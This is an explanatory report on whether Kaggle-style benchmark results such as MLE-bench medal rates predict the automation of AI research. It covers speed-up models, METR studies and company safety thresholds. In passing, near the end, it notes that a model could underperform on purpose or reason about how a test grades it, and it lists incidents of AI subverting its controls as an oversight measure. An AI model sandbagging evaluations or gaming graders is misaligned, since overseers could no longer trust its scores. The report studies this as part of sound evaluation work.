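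That number matters because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for the AI Scientist. At that price, a developer could produce 20 papers for $300. If each had a 10% chance of acceptance, and decisions were again independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 88%. Repeated attempts raise medal rates in the same way, but MLE-bench results are reported with the number of attempts the agent had.

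Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. Kirgis and colleagues add that reviewers often lack expertise in a paper's exact topic, and that NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every technical detail. A reviewer with only a few hours could easily miss a circular measure, especially in a well-written paper.

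Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one 2025 conference were probably AI-generated. Automated reviewing has its own weaknesses. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one study in which fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance, and another in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score. In the shadow evaluations, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone.

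Acceptance will be even harder to interpret at venues where AI systems do all the reviewing. The organisers of a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on automated research cite a conference held that year as the first such venue, and plan their own trial of public AI reviews. An AI-written paper accepted this way has been reviewed only by other language models, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

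Judging everything a system produces avoids the problem of hidden failures. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 papers from several AI systems through automated review, which accepted 10. *FARS* (2026) collected 282 expert reviews of 140 papers from a single system. The experts found some strong work, but their ratings were markedly lower than the Stanford reviewer's. The Stanford reviewer also scored 71 papers from the original AI Scientist, the predecessor of the version that passed at the workshop. Those papers averaged 2.29 out of 10, and none reached the tool's acceptance threshold of 6.

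## How much would automating competition-style work speed up AI research?

The agents in the shadow evaluations did the engineering well but the research badly. They could still change AI research a great deal if most of it consists of implementing, running and tuning experiments, because they would take over that work.

### The case that AI research is mostly engineering

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that the field mostly advances by a routine. Researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or computing power, fix what breaks and scale up again. They also rerun existing experiments with many different settings. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Clark doesn't think AI systems can invent such ideas yet, but he thinks they could still improve themselves,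 only more slowly. He sees at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

MLE-bench is one of several benchmarks Clark cites. The best medal rate on it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from the accompanying code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. In a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic's models went from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them.

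Clark's use of the medal rate is fair, since he doesn't claim that medals alone show research ability. The two medal figures come from different scaffolds as well as different models, so better models may explain only part of the rise. A larger problem is that combining benchmarks only helps with flaws that differ between them. Nearly all the tests he cites have results that a program can score, so they could all rise together while agents remained poor at the work that no score covers. Clark allows for this too, concluding that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it isn't yet clear how much of AI research it can automate.

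### Where researchers' time goes

His argument depends on how much of AI research is engineering. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. They divide the work between engineers and scientists, roughly along the line between research engineering and research taste, but they found little data on how much time each kind of work takes.

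Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit on automation, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A scientist at a frontier company named human time as a major constraint, but expected it to disappear once models could judge their own answers.

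Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also work for businesses that benefit from optimism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample wasn't random.

METR got more specific answers in 2026 from two of the most prolific contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun. Both said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. For a single record, one spent about 20 hours experimenting before seeing a promising sign. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick, and in one case took ten minutes. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

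An agent could help a lot here because it can test bad ideas much faster than a person can, but somebody still has to think of ideas worth testing. Computing power may matter less in the speedrun than elsewhere, since the model trains in under two minutes.

### Amdahl's law

People who doubt that automating engineering would transform AI research often appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share p of the work becomes k times faster. That share now takes p/k, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

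1/((1 − p) + p/k).

If agents do 60% of a project's work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its original time, so it goes about 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the work automated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, making them faster adds very little, and the overall speed-up depends almost entirely on how much of the work they can do. Amdahl's law therefore limits how much they can accelerate research, but the acceleration could still be large. A speed-up of 2.5 would fit five years of research into two.

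In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one part of the program that trains Gemini 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, according to a company announcement that METR quotes. By Amdahl's law, that part must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law treats the remaining work as fixed, but running many more experiments can partly replace good judgement. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, and one in fifty of an agent's. If the agent tests 100 ideas while she tests five, on average it will find two that work and she will find one. This only helps if the tests are reliable and take little time and compute.

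Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this kind of trade-off. In his model, a research team divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make as much progress as it can. Let p be the share of tasks that machines do, and k how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. Compared with a team that uses only people, progress then speeds up by a factor of

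1/((1 − p) + p/kˢ)^(1/s),

where s is between 0 and 1 and measures how strictly the tasks depend on one another. When s is 1, extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When s is 0.5 and k is 100, automating 60% of the tasks gives a speed-up of 4.7 instead of 2.5, and automating 90% gives 28 instead of 9.2. So two people who agree on how much of the work agents can do may still expect very different results. Attempts to estimate a related quantity, how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power, have been inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

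People whose work is automated can also move to the remaining work. Suppose three engineers spend six weeks implementing an experiment, and two scientists spend another four weeks planning it and interpreting the results. If agents do the engineering in half a day, the project takes about four weeks instead of ten. If the engineers then join the scientists, and five people do the scientists' work two and a half times as fast as two, the project takes less than two weeks. In practice, the gain may be smaller, because the engineers may lack the experience to do the scientists' work and several people can't easily share one decision. This extra gain also applies only when p is a share of the project's duration. If p is a share of all staff hours, the formula already includes the gain from engineers finding other useful work.

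A shortage of computing power, by contrast, reduces the speedup. Much of an experiment's time goes to waiting for a model to train, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten that wait. If half of the automated 60% is waiting, agents speed up only 30% of the project, and the overall speedup falls from a factor of 2.5 to 1.4. A company can run more experiments at once only if it has enough chips, and experiments already use a lot of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and most of the rest to experiments.

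Finally, p can change. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems take on more and more of the work until people do none of it. In another, researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central even as research speeds up.

### The apple-picking model

An agent may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. In their model, an agent picks faster and more cheaply than people, but it can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach every apple.

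Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. A team spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples, 60 of them within the agent's reach, and the agent finds apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If $260,000 spent on people would pick 23 apples, the same money spent on the agent picks about 56. A second $260,000 spent on the agent picks only four more, because few apples are left within its reach, while people would pick ten. The team should therefore start with the agent and switch to people after the first $260,000.

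In this model, agents can improve on the best human result without being able to replace people. Running an agent once may be worth a week of one person's work, but running it twice isn't worth two weeks. RE-Bench showed a similar pattern in 2024, when agents beat experts over two hours but lost to them over 32 hours.

In this model, progress jumps when each new generation of agents picks the apples that have just come within its reach. People then carry on at the same proportional rate as before, whereas in the usual economic models better AI makes research permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new AI models so often.

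In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but he didn't consider them novel research.

However, an apple counts as low if an agent can pick it, so we can't use the model to predict how many low apples are left. Cunningham and Shetty guess that many remain in prompts and scaffolds, which researchers can test cheaply, and fewer in the main training of large models, where tests are slow and expensive. They also leave out two ways people and agents help each other. People work faster with AI assistance, and a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find. For example, when someone invents an optimiser, agents can tune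 its settings.

### How far an agent gets before people overtake it

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which measures an agent's ability in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the nanoGPT speedrun. From the interviews and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record, it calculated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models work on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to about $10,000 each for the model and its GPUs.

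Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. With that much money, the agent achieved an improvement of about 1.3% (3,300/2,500), the same as people would. With $10,000, people would reach 4%, but the agent reached only about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero.

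The result depends heavily on how much human progress costs. If each 1% gain cost people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, partly because it couldn't count the research behind ideas that entrants borrowed from papers. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would waste less. Both points suggest that the true horizons are longer. But the speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 was good enough to accept. Some of the rest came from changes fitted too closely to this target.

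Newer models may also do better, as Claude Fable 5 did on the speedrun's optimiser track. If an agent stayed ahead of people at any budget, it would have no horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. The measure doesn't cover people working with agents, who may do better than either alone.

### Are discoveries coming faster?

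If agents were greatly speeding up this kind of work, the best known results should be improving faster than before. In August 2026 METR looked for signs of this in seven optimisation problems with long public records:

- training a small language model, in the nanoGPT speedrun
- training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset
- compressing a large file of Wikipedia text
- improving the chess program Stockfish
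- making the commercial program Gurobi faster at mixed-integer programming, a technique for planning and scheduling
- finding better solutions to a public library of mixed-integer problems
- lowering the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply large matrices

None of them showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, has risen by about 50 points a year since 2013, and METR found no sign of a recent change. An AI system from Hiverge cut the CIFAR-10 record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but that isn't outstanding compared with past improvements in the contest.

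Three of these records could hardly have shown an acceleration in 2026. The compression record last changed in October 2023, the latest matrix result is from 2024, and Gurobi's annual figures end in 2025. The evidence rests mainly on the other four, and one of those, nanoGPT, is ambiguous. After several slow months, entrants began setting new nanoGPT records regularly in September 2025, and some may have used AI without saying so.

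Other kinds of discovery have clearly sped up. The number of security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. METR suggests that the difference may be because people have spent more on searching for flaws, language models are better at finding them, or the data is more complete. Another possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that a program no agent has searched before may still have many flaws that are easy to find.

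AI companies may also be keeping their improvements secret, because cheaper training gives them an advantage over competitors. Public records therefore can't show how fast optimisation is moving inside the companies, only that agents haven't transformed public optimisation work.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI could make research more productive, leading to more efficient algorithms and then to still better AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

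Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Three numbers determine the strength of the loop:

- **Return to research:** about 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort goes with about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
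- **Effect of efficiency on ability:** about 6.5. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).
- **Effect of ability on research:** unknown. This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The third number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

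To see how close that is, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 hadn't clearly shown any gain. The best models improved by about 16 points in between, which works out to a productivity gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56. Roughly, a one-point improvement would eventually lead to another 0.56 points, those to another 0.32, and so on, leveling off at a total of about 2.3 points.

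Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster staff don't speed up every part of research. But the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate is very rough, and a modest change in any of the three numbers could move the result across the threshold.

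An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but no improvement to it can save more than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI will probably help most with the parts of training that researchers can test cheaply. Even full automation of research might not speed up progress for long if new ideas became much harder to find or chips ran short.

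### What each side can claim

Someone who sees medals as an early indicator can fairly argue that agents don't need research taste to speed up research. If agents took over 60% of the work, research could go more than twice as fast even if they invented no new methods. The feedback loop may also be more than halfway to sustaining itself. Public records also leave out whatever AI companies have achieved in private.

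Someone who thinks medals measure a narrower skill can reply that the large speed-up hasn't appeared in the speedrun, where it should be easiest to see because, much like a competition, the speedrun has a fixed score and cheap experiments. People overtook METR's agents after a few thousand dollars of spending. This is good evidence about the models METR tested, but weaker evidence about their successors, because the apple-picking model predicts a new jump when an AI model's reach improves.

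More data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress tend to treat each bottleneck as temporary, while people who expect slow progress think the tasks AI has automated so far were unusually easy to specify and check. Figures from inside AI companies would help more. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

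## Do medals give early warning of AI research automation?

Finding out how much automated engineering speeds up research may take years, but companies and governments have to choose safety measures before then. A test on which scores rise well before AI systems take over research would help them, and MLE-bench is one candidate.

### What an early indicator has to do

A test that gives early warning of research automation needs properties similar to those that make building permits a good early indicator of house building. Permits rise months before the houses appear, they are tied to the houses because builders need a permit before they can start, and they keep rising as builders plan more homes.

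To give early warning of research automation, a benchmark's scores have to rise before it happens, early enough for someone to act. The scores and the automation also have to share a cause. If medal rates rise because models are getting better at running experiments, some automation of research should follow, but it may not if the cause is a better program for entering Kaggle contests. The benchmark also has to keep separating stronger systems from weaker ones as scores go up. If every new model gets nearly full marks, no one can tell from the marks which model is close to automating research.

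### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

In their 2024 paper on MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark "likely possesses the capability to execute many open-ended ML tasks". Nobody could check this then because the best agent won medals in 16.9% of its attempts. We can now, because *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 70.7% for a system developed at Google and Johns Hopkins University.

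Each system in this table had the highest published medal rate of its time, or close to it. The table leaves out systems that used leaked test answers.

| Date | System and language model | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 16.9 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 31.6 |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6 |
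| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7 |

Some published figures are higher. A system called Disarray reached 77.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard in February 2026, but its developers report that it used leaked answers. Several of the contests have such leaks. In one, entrants predict whether a stranger will grant someone's request for a free pizza, and the data include a column for the giver's username, which reveals the outcome.

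Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report 80.0% for their own system. For each contest, they excluded attempts they considered contaminated, then counted the remaining attempt with the best official score. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because an ordinary entrant has to choose a submission without seeing its test score.

### Better scaffolds or better models

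Better language models explain only part of the rise. These pairs of results differ mainly in one respect.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Scaffold: ML-Master to InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | 29.3 | 36.4 |
| Model: Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Famou-Agent 2.0 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
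| Model: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | MLEvolve, 12 hours | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| Time: 12 to 24 hours | PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Time: 24 to 48 hours | Pro² Agent | 70.7 | 76.0 |

Every change of scaffold or time limit here raised the medal rate more than either change of model. But these aren't clean experiments, because hardware varied and developers are more likely to publish a scaffold if it wins more medals. Some of the gain from 48 hours could also be luck. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent only once with each time limit, and ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals, a spread of four percentage points.

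Tests within a single system give better evidence. Pro² Agent lists the problems that are probably holding back the score and gives each possible remedy a confidence between 0 and 1. It then tests the remedies one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest confidence after dividing by one more than the number of experiments already run on that problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem tested three times gets 0.8/4 = 0.2, so a remedy with a confidence of 0.3 for an untested problem goes first.

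Chen and colleagues compared this approach with a simple coding loop that used the same models. On the 22 easier contests, Pro² Agent's first complete solution won a medal 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the simple loop's. *ScienceFlow* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Its agent can return to a saved earlier version of its work when an approach fails. Without this procedure, its medal rate on the easier contests fell from 80.3% to 66.7%. The team also estimates that using one GPU per contest instead of two would have lowered its overall medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%.

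Better models matter too, and a strong one no longer needs a scaffold built for Kaggle to win medals in most of the contests. Li, Murtadha and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a general coding tool, and it won medals in 73.3% of them. GPT-4o reached at most 4.4% with the general-purpose scaffolds of 2024. The model doesn't account for the whole gain, because Claude Code is a better tool than those scaffolds and could run up to eight experiments at once on H100 GPUs. The run was also expensive, at $38,370, or about $510 per contest.

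### Whether the skill carries over

The medal rate therefore depends on at least two things, the model and the scaffold, and they probably affect research differently. A better model should help with almost any research task, while a better scaffold helps only if its methods work outside competitions.

Chen and colleagues tested Pro² Agent, which shares the highest published medal rate, on PostTrainBench, a more research-like task in which agents train four base language models to do well on seven tests. Pro² Agent didn't come near the top. It scored 30.7, while Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8 in Claude Code, and versions of the base models trained by their own developers scored 51.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supervises Pro² Agent's work, scored 22.0 in an ordinary coding tool, so the scaffold probably helps here too, although Pro² Agent had 24 hours on a slower GPU and the ordinary tool had 10 hours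 on a faster one.

Claude Opus 4.8 provides a more direct check on the 2024 prediction because it has also attempted whole research questions. In the shadow evaluations, it did the engineering almost without help, but experts rejected both of its papers. Chan and colleagues were right if "open-ended ML tasks" means long engineering projects in which the agent decides how to reach a stated goal. But if the phrase means research that experts on the question would accept, a model can solve nearly three-quarters of MLE-bench and still fail. The two tests used different scaffolds, and two papers are a small sample, but the gap between the results is wide.

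Medals could have raised a false alarm as early as 2024. A person needs five gold medals to become a Kaggle grandmaster, and Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview averaged seven across the benchmark, but the same agent sometimes failed to submit a valid file. The researchers listed several reasons not to take the comparison with grandmasters literally. They also pointed out that models scored almost perfectly on some simpler coding tests but had not automated the job of a software engineer.

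### Whether medals still separate the best systems

The easier contests are no longer very informative. In the comparison published with ScienceFlow, five systems each win medals at the same rate, 80.3%, on the 22 easier contests, although their overall rates range from 61.3% to 70.2%. Almost all the recent progress has come on the 38 contests of medium complexity, where o1-preview won medals in about 8% of attempts and ScienceFlow wins them in about 75%. ScienceFlow's medal rate on the 15 hardest contests is 44%, which leaves room for measurable improvement.

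Failing to win a medal sometimes reveals little about an agent's ability. *MLE-World* points out that 150 teams have a perfect score in a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs. An agent that scores 0.99996 out of 1 there wins no medal. Medal counts also hide progress in contests where no agent can win a medal, because an agent can climb from last place to the middle of the ranking without changing the count.

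Medal thresholds can reverse a comparison between two agents. On 17 contests, a basic version of AIDE won gold twice as often as a version with a search method called Fusion (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%). But the Fusion version submitted valid solutions more often and ranked about ten percentiles higher on average. Praxist's advantage over Claude Code also depends on the thresholds. On the 70 contests where both have a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and Praxist in 33.

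The average percentile tracks gradual progress better than medals do, and *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on it. But percentiles also depend on human rankings from years ago, and they will stop rising when agents beat nearly everyone.

### What AI companies say about their own research

Since the 2024 paper, AI companies have begun to publish estimates of the share of their research that AI systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the reported increase.

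In the same month, OpenAI made the related claim that it had built an automated research intern, in *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company uses AI in its research. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes a definition of the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company set this goal in autumn 2025 and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

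OpenAI's AI research intern still depends on people to decide what needs doing, and agents take on limited pieces of that work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent labour measures how much work staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's chief scientist is already worried about the automation of AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, around the time the company shared those details, he published a post asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

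### Why two rising series don't settle the question

Medal rates rose before AI-led research did, so someone who trusts medals could argue that they give early warning. The best medal rate passed 50% in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's estimate of less than 1%.

Many other things also rose over the same period, including spending on chips and the number of people who use AI tools. Any two quantities that rise in a straight line have a correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated. To learn more, we would have to check whether sudden jumps in medals above the trend come before jumps in research.

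The largest jump in the table is a poor candidate for an early warning. Between October and December 2025, Famou-Agent gained 16 points from a new scaffold with the same language model. That gain gives us no reason to expect more automated research at Anthropic or OpenAI, unless they adopted similar methods.

The later figures don't match well either. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's estimate went from under 1% to 26%, while the best medal rate in the table rose by only six points. Scores on TasteVal, which tests experiment design, rose fastest in much the same period. The medal rate and Anthropic's estimate are consistent with two explanations. The earlier rise in medals may already have been the warning, or the medal benchmark may have been running out of contests that agents could newly win and no longer measured improvements that mattered for research.

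A better test would be to run many models in the same scaffold as they come out, then check whether those that win more medals later do more research than others released at the same time. Comparing models of the same age controls for the general upward trend. Even then, AI systems will take over research only once, so we can't use past cases to count how often a high medal rate is a false alarm.

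### What a high or low score should change

We can still work out how much a medal rate should change our expectations. Suppose that before looking at any medals, we think there is a 10% chance that research automation is less than two years away. The numbers here and below are invented.

If automation is that close, the best agents will almost certainly do well in competitions, so we assume a high score in 95% of such cases. If it isn't close, they may do well anyway, since standard methods and a good scaffold win many medals. We assume a high score in 60% of those cases. In 1,000 imagined cases, we would then expect:

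| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is near | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Automation isn't near | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

Automation is near in 95 of the 635 cases with a high score (about 15%) and in 5 of the 365 cases with a low score (about 1.4%). A high score therefore raises our estimate from 10% to about 15%, while a low score lowers it to about 1.4%.

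The test is better at ruling out research automation than at showing that it is close, because a system that can do research should also do well in competitions, but one that does well in competitions often can't do research. The medal rate of 16.9% in October 2024 was a much stronger reason to think that automation wasn't close than the current rate of 70% is to think that it is.

As more models pass, the test becomes less useful. If agents also got high scores in 95% of the cases where automation isn't near, the probability that it is near would stay at 10% whether the score was high or low.

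A harder test could give the early warning that medals can't. If agents passed it in 60% of cases where automation is near and 5% of cases where it isn't, a pass would raise the probability that automation is near from 10% to 57%, and a failure would lower it to 4.5%. Asking agents to answer unpublished research questions may be closer to this kind of test, but nobody has run enough of these evaluations to estimate these percentages.

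A low score also rules out automation only if the test brought out the model's full ability. A weak scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, as it did with GPT-4o in 2024. If a poor scaffold gave low scores in 30 of the 100 cases where automation is near, instead of 5, and changed nothing else, the probability that automation is near would still be nearly 8% after a low score. A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on models that reason about how a test will grade them, which is one reason to look at what the model did as well as its score.

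### How companies have used these results

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, and companies try to determine whether a model has reached one before they release it. A test is useful for this if failing it is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. It stops being useful in this way once every model passes.

OpenAI included MLE-bench among the tests of "model autonomy" in its December 2024 system card for o1, and rated the model's risk in that category as low. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, it reported results on 30 of the MLE-bench contests as part of its assessment of AI self-improvement, which also included writing code for OpenAI's own projects and reproducing published papers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its "High" threshold.

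Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Poor results on Kaggle contests are some evidence that a model falls short, but good results don't show that it has reached the threshold, which depends on how much more OpenAI's researchers get done. The debugging problems in the company's 2026 cards are closer to that research because they come from its own delayed projects. OpenAI now says that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the threshold, and a medal rate couldn't have shown otherwise for a model this strong.

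Anthropic has relied mainly on its own optimisation tasks, and Google DeepMind on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. Like competitions, both have scores that a program can compute, so they can run into the same problem. Anthropic reported this problem in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so those tests could no longer show that it was below the next threshold.

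Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools. The survey covered the real job, which makes it clearly better than an automated score, but it was small and its respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

### Other measures proposed in 2026

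*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests what else companies could track. It treats tests of ability as early indicators of whether AI could automate research, but says it's unclear how far high scores lead to higher productivity in real workplaces. Most of its other measures would show whether automation is happening and whether people can still oversee it.

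| Measure | What it would add to a medal rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI systems | Whether an ability shows up in controlled comparisons with people | Takes much more effort than a benchmark |
| Records of how researchers spend their time | Which parts of research people still do | Needs time-tracking software |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as other research | People may misjudge their own productivity |
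| Number of researchers, and spending on computing compared with staff | How far AI is replacing human labour | Companies may want to keep the figures secret |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people are giving up control over important choices | Someone has to decide which decisions count |
| Reviews of errors that got past human checks | Whether oversight is keeping up with the amount of AI work | Takes the most effort of the oversight measures |
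| Incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls | Whether more automation is making research less safe | Companies may report them only in confidence |

Several of these measures matter more in combination. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be seriously concerned if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more faults in AI-written work. A medal rate wouldn't show either trend. They also recommend comparing progress in automating safety research with progress in automating the research that makes models more capable. Safety may be harder to automate because it's harder to measure, and a benchmark of Kaggle contests doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of research.

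Most of these measures would give little advance warning, however. Spending shifts from staff to computing only once a company has started to rely on AI. Scores on ability tests can rise earlier, but they are a less certain guide to what will follow. A company would need both kinds of measure, and it could decide in advance what to do if, for example, agents started to pass hard research tests while its researchers were still doing most of the work.

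The tests of ability could also become more informative. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests into five levels by the strongest claim they can support. Tests at the first level can show only that work looks plausible. Most of the tests it classifies are at the second level, which can show that a task was done correctly under stated conditions. RE-Bench reaches the fourth level because it compares agents with experts under controlled conditions. The fifth level is a real scientific contribution, which the survey leaves as a direction for future tests.

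Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting the budget and how developers chose among attempts, because a system that wins once in eight tries may not win on the first. Reporting both for medals would prevent comparisons like the one between Praxist's 80.0% and single-attempt results.

MLE-bench could give a clearer signal if someone ran each new model in one fixed scaffold as well as in the best one available. Higher scores in the fixed scaffold would point to better models, while higher scores only in the best one would point to better scaffolds. The benchmark's maintainers plan a second version that corrects the known faults, and new contests would reduce the chance that models have already seen the solutions. Neither change would require agents to choose their own question or metric, so a company would still have to test those skills separately.
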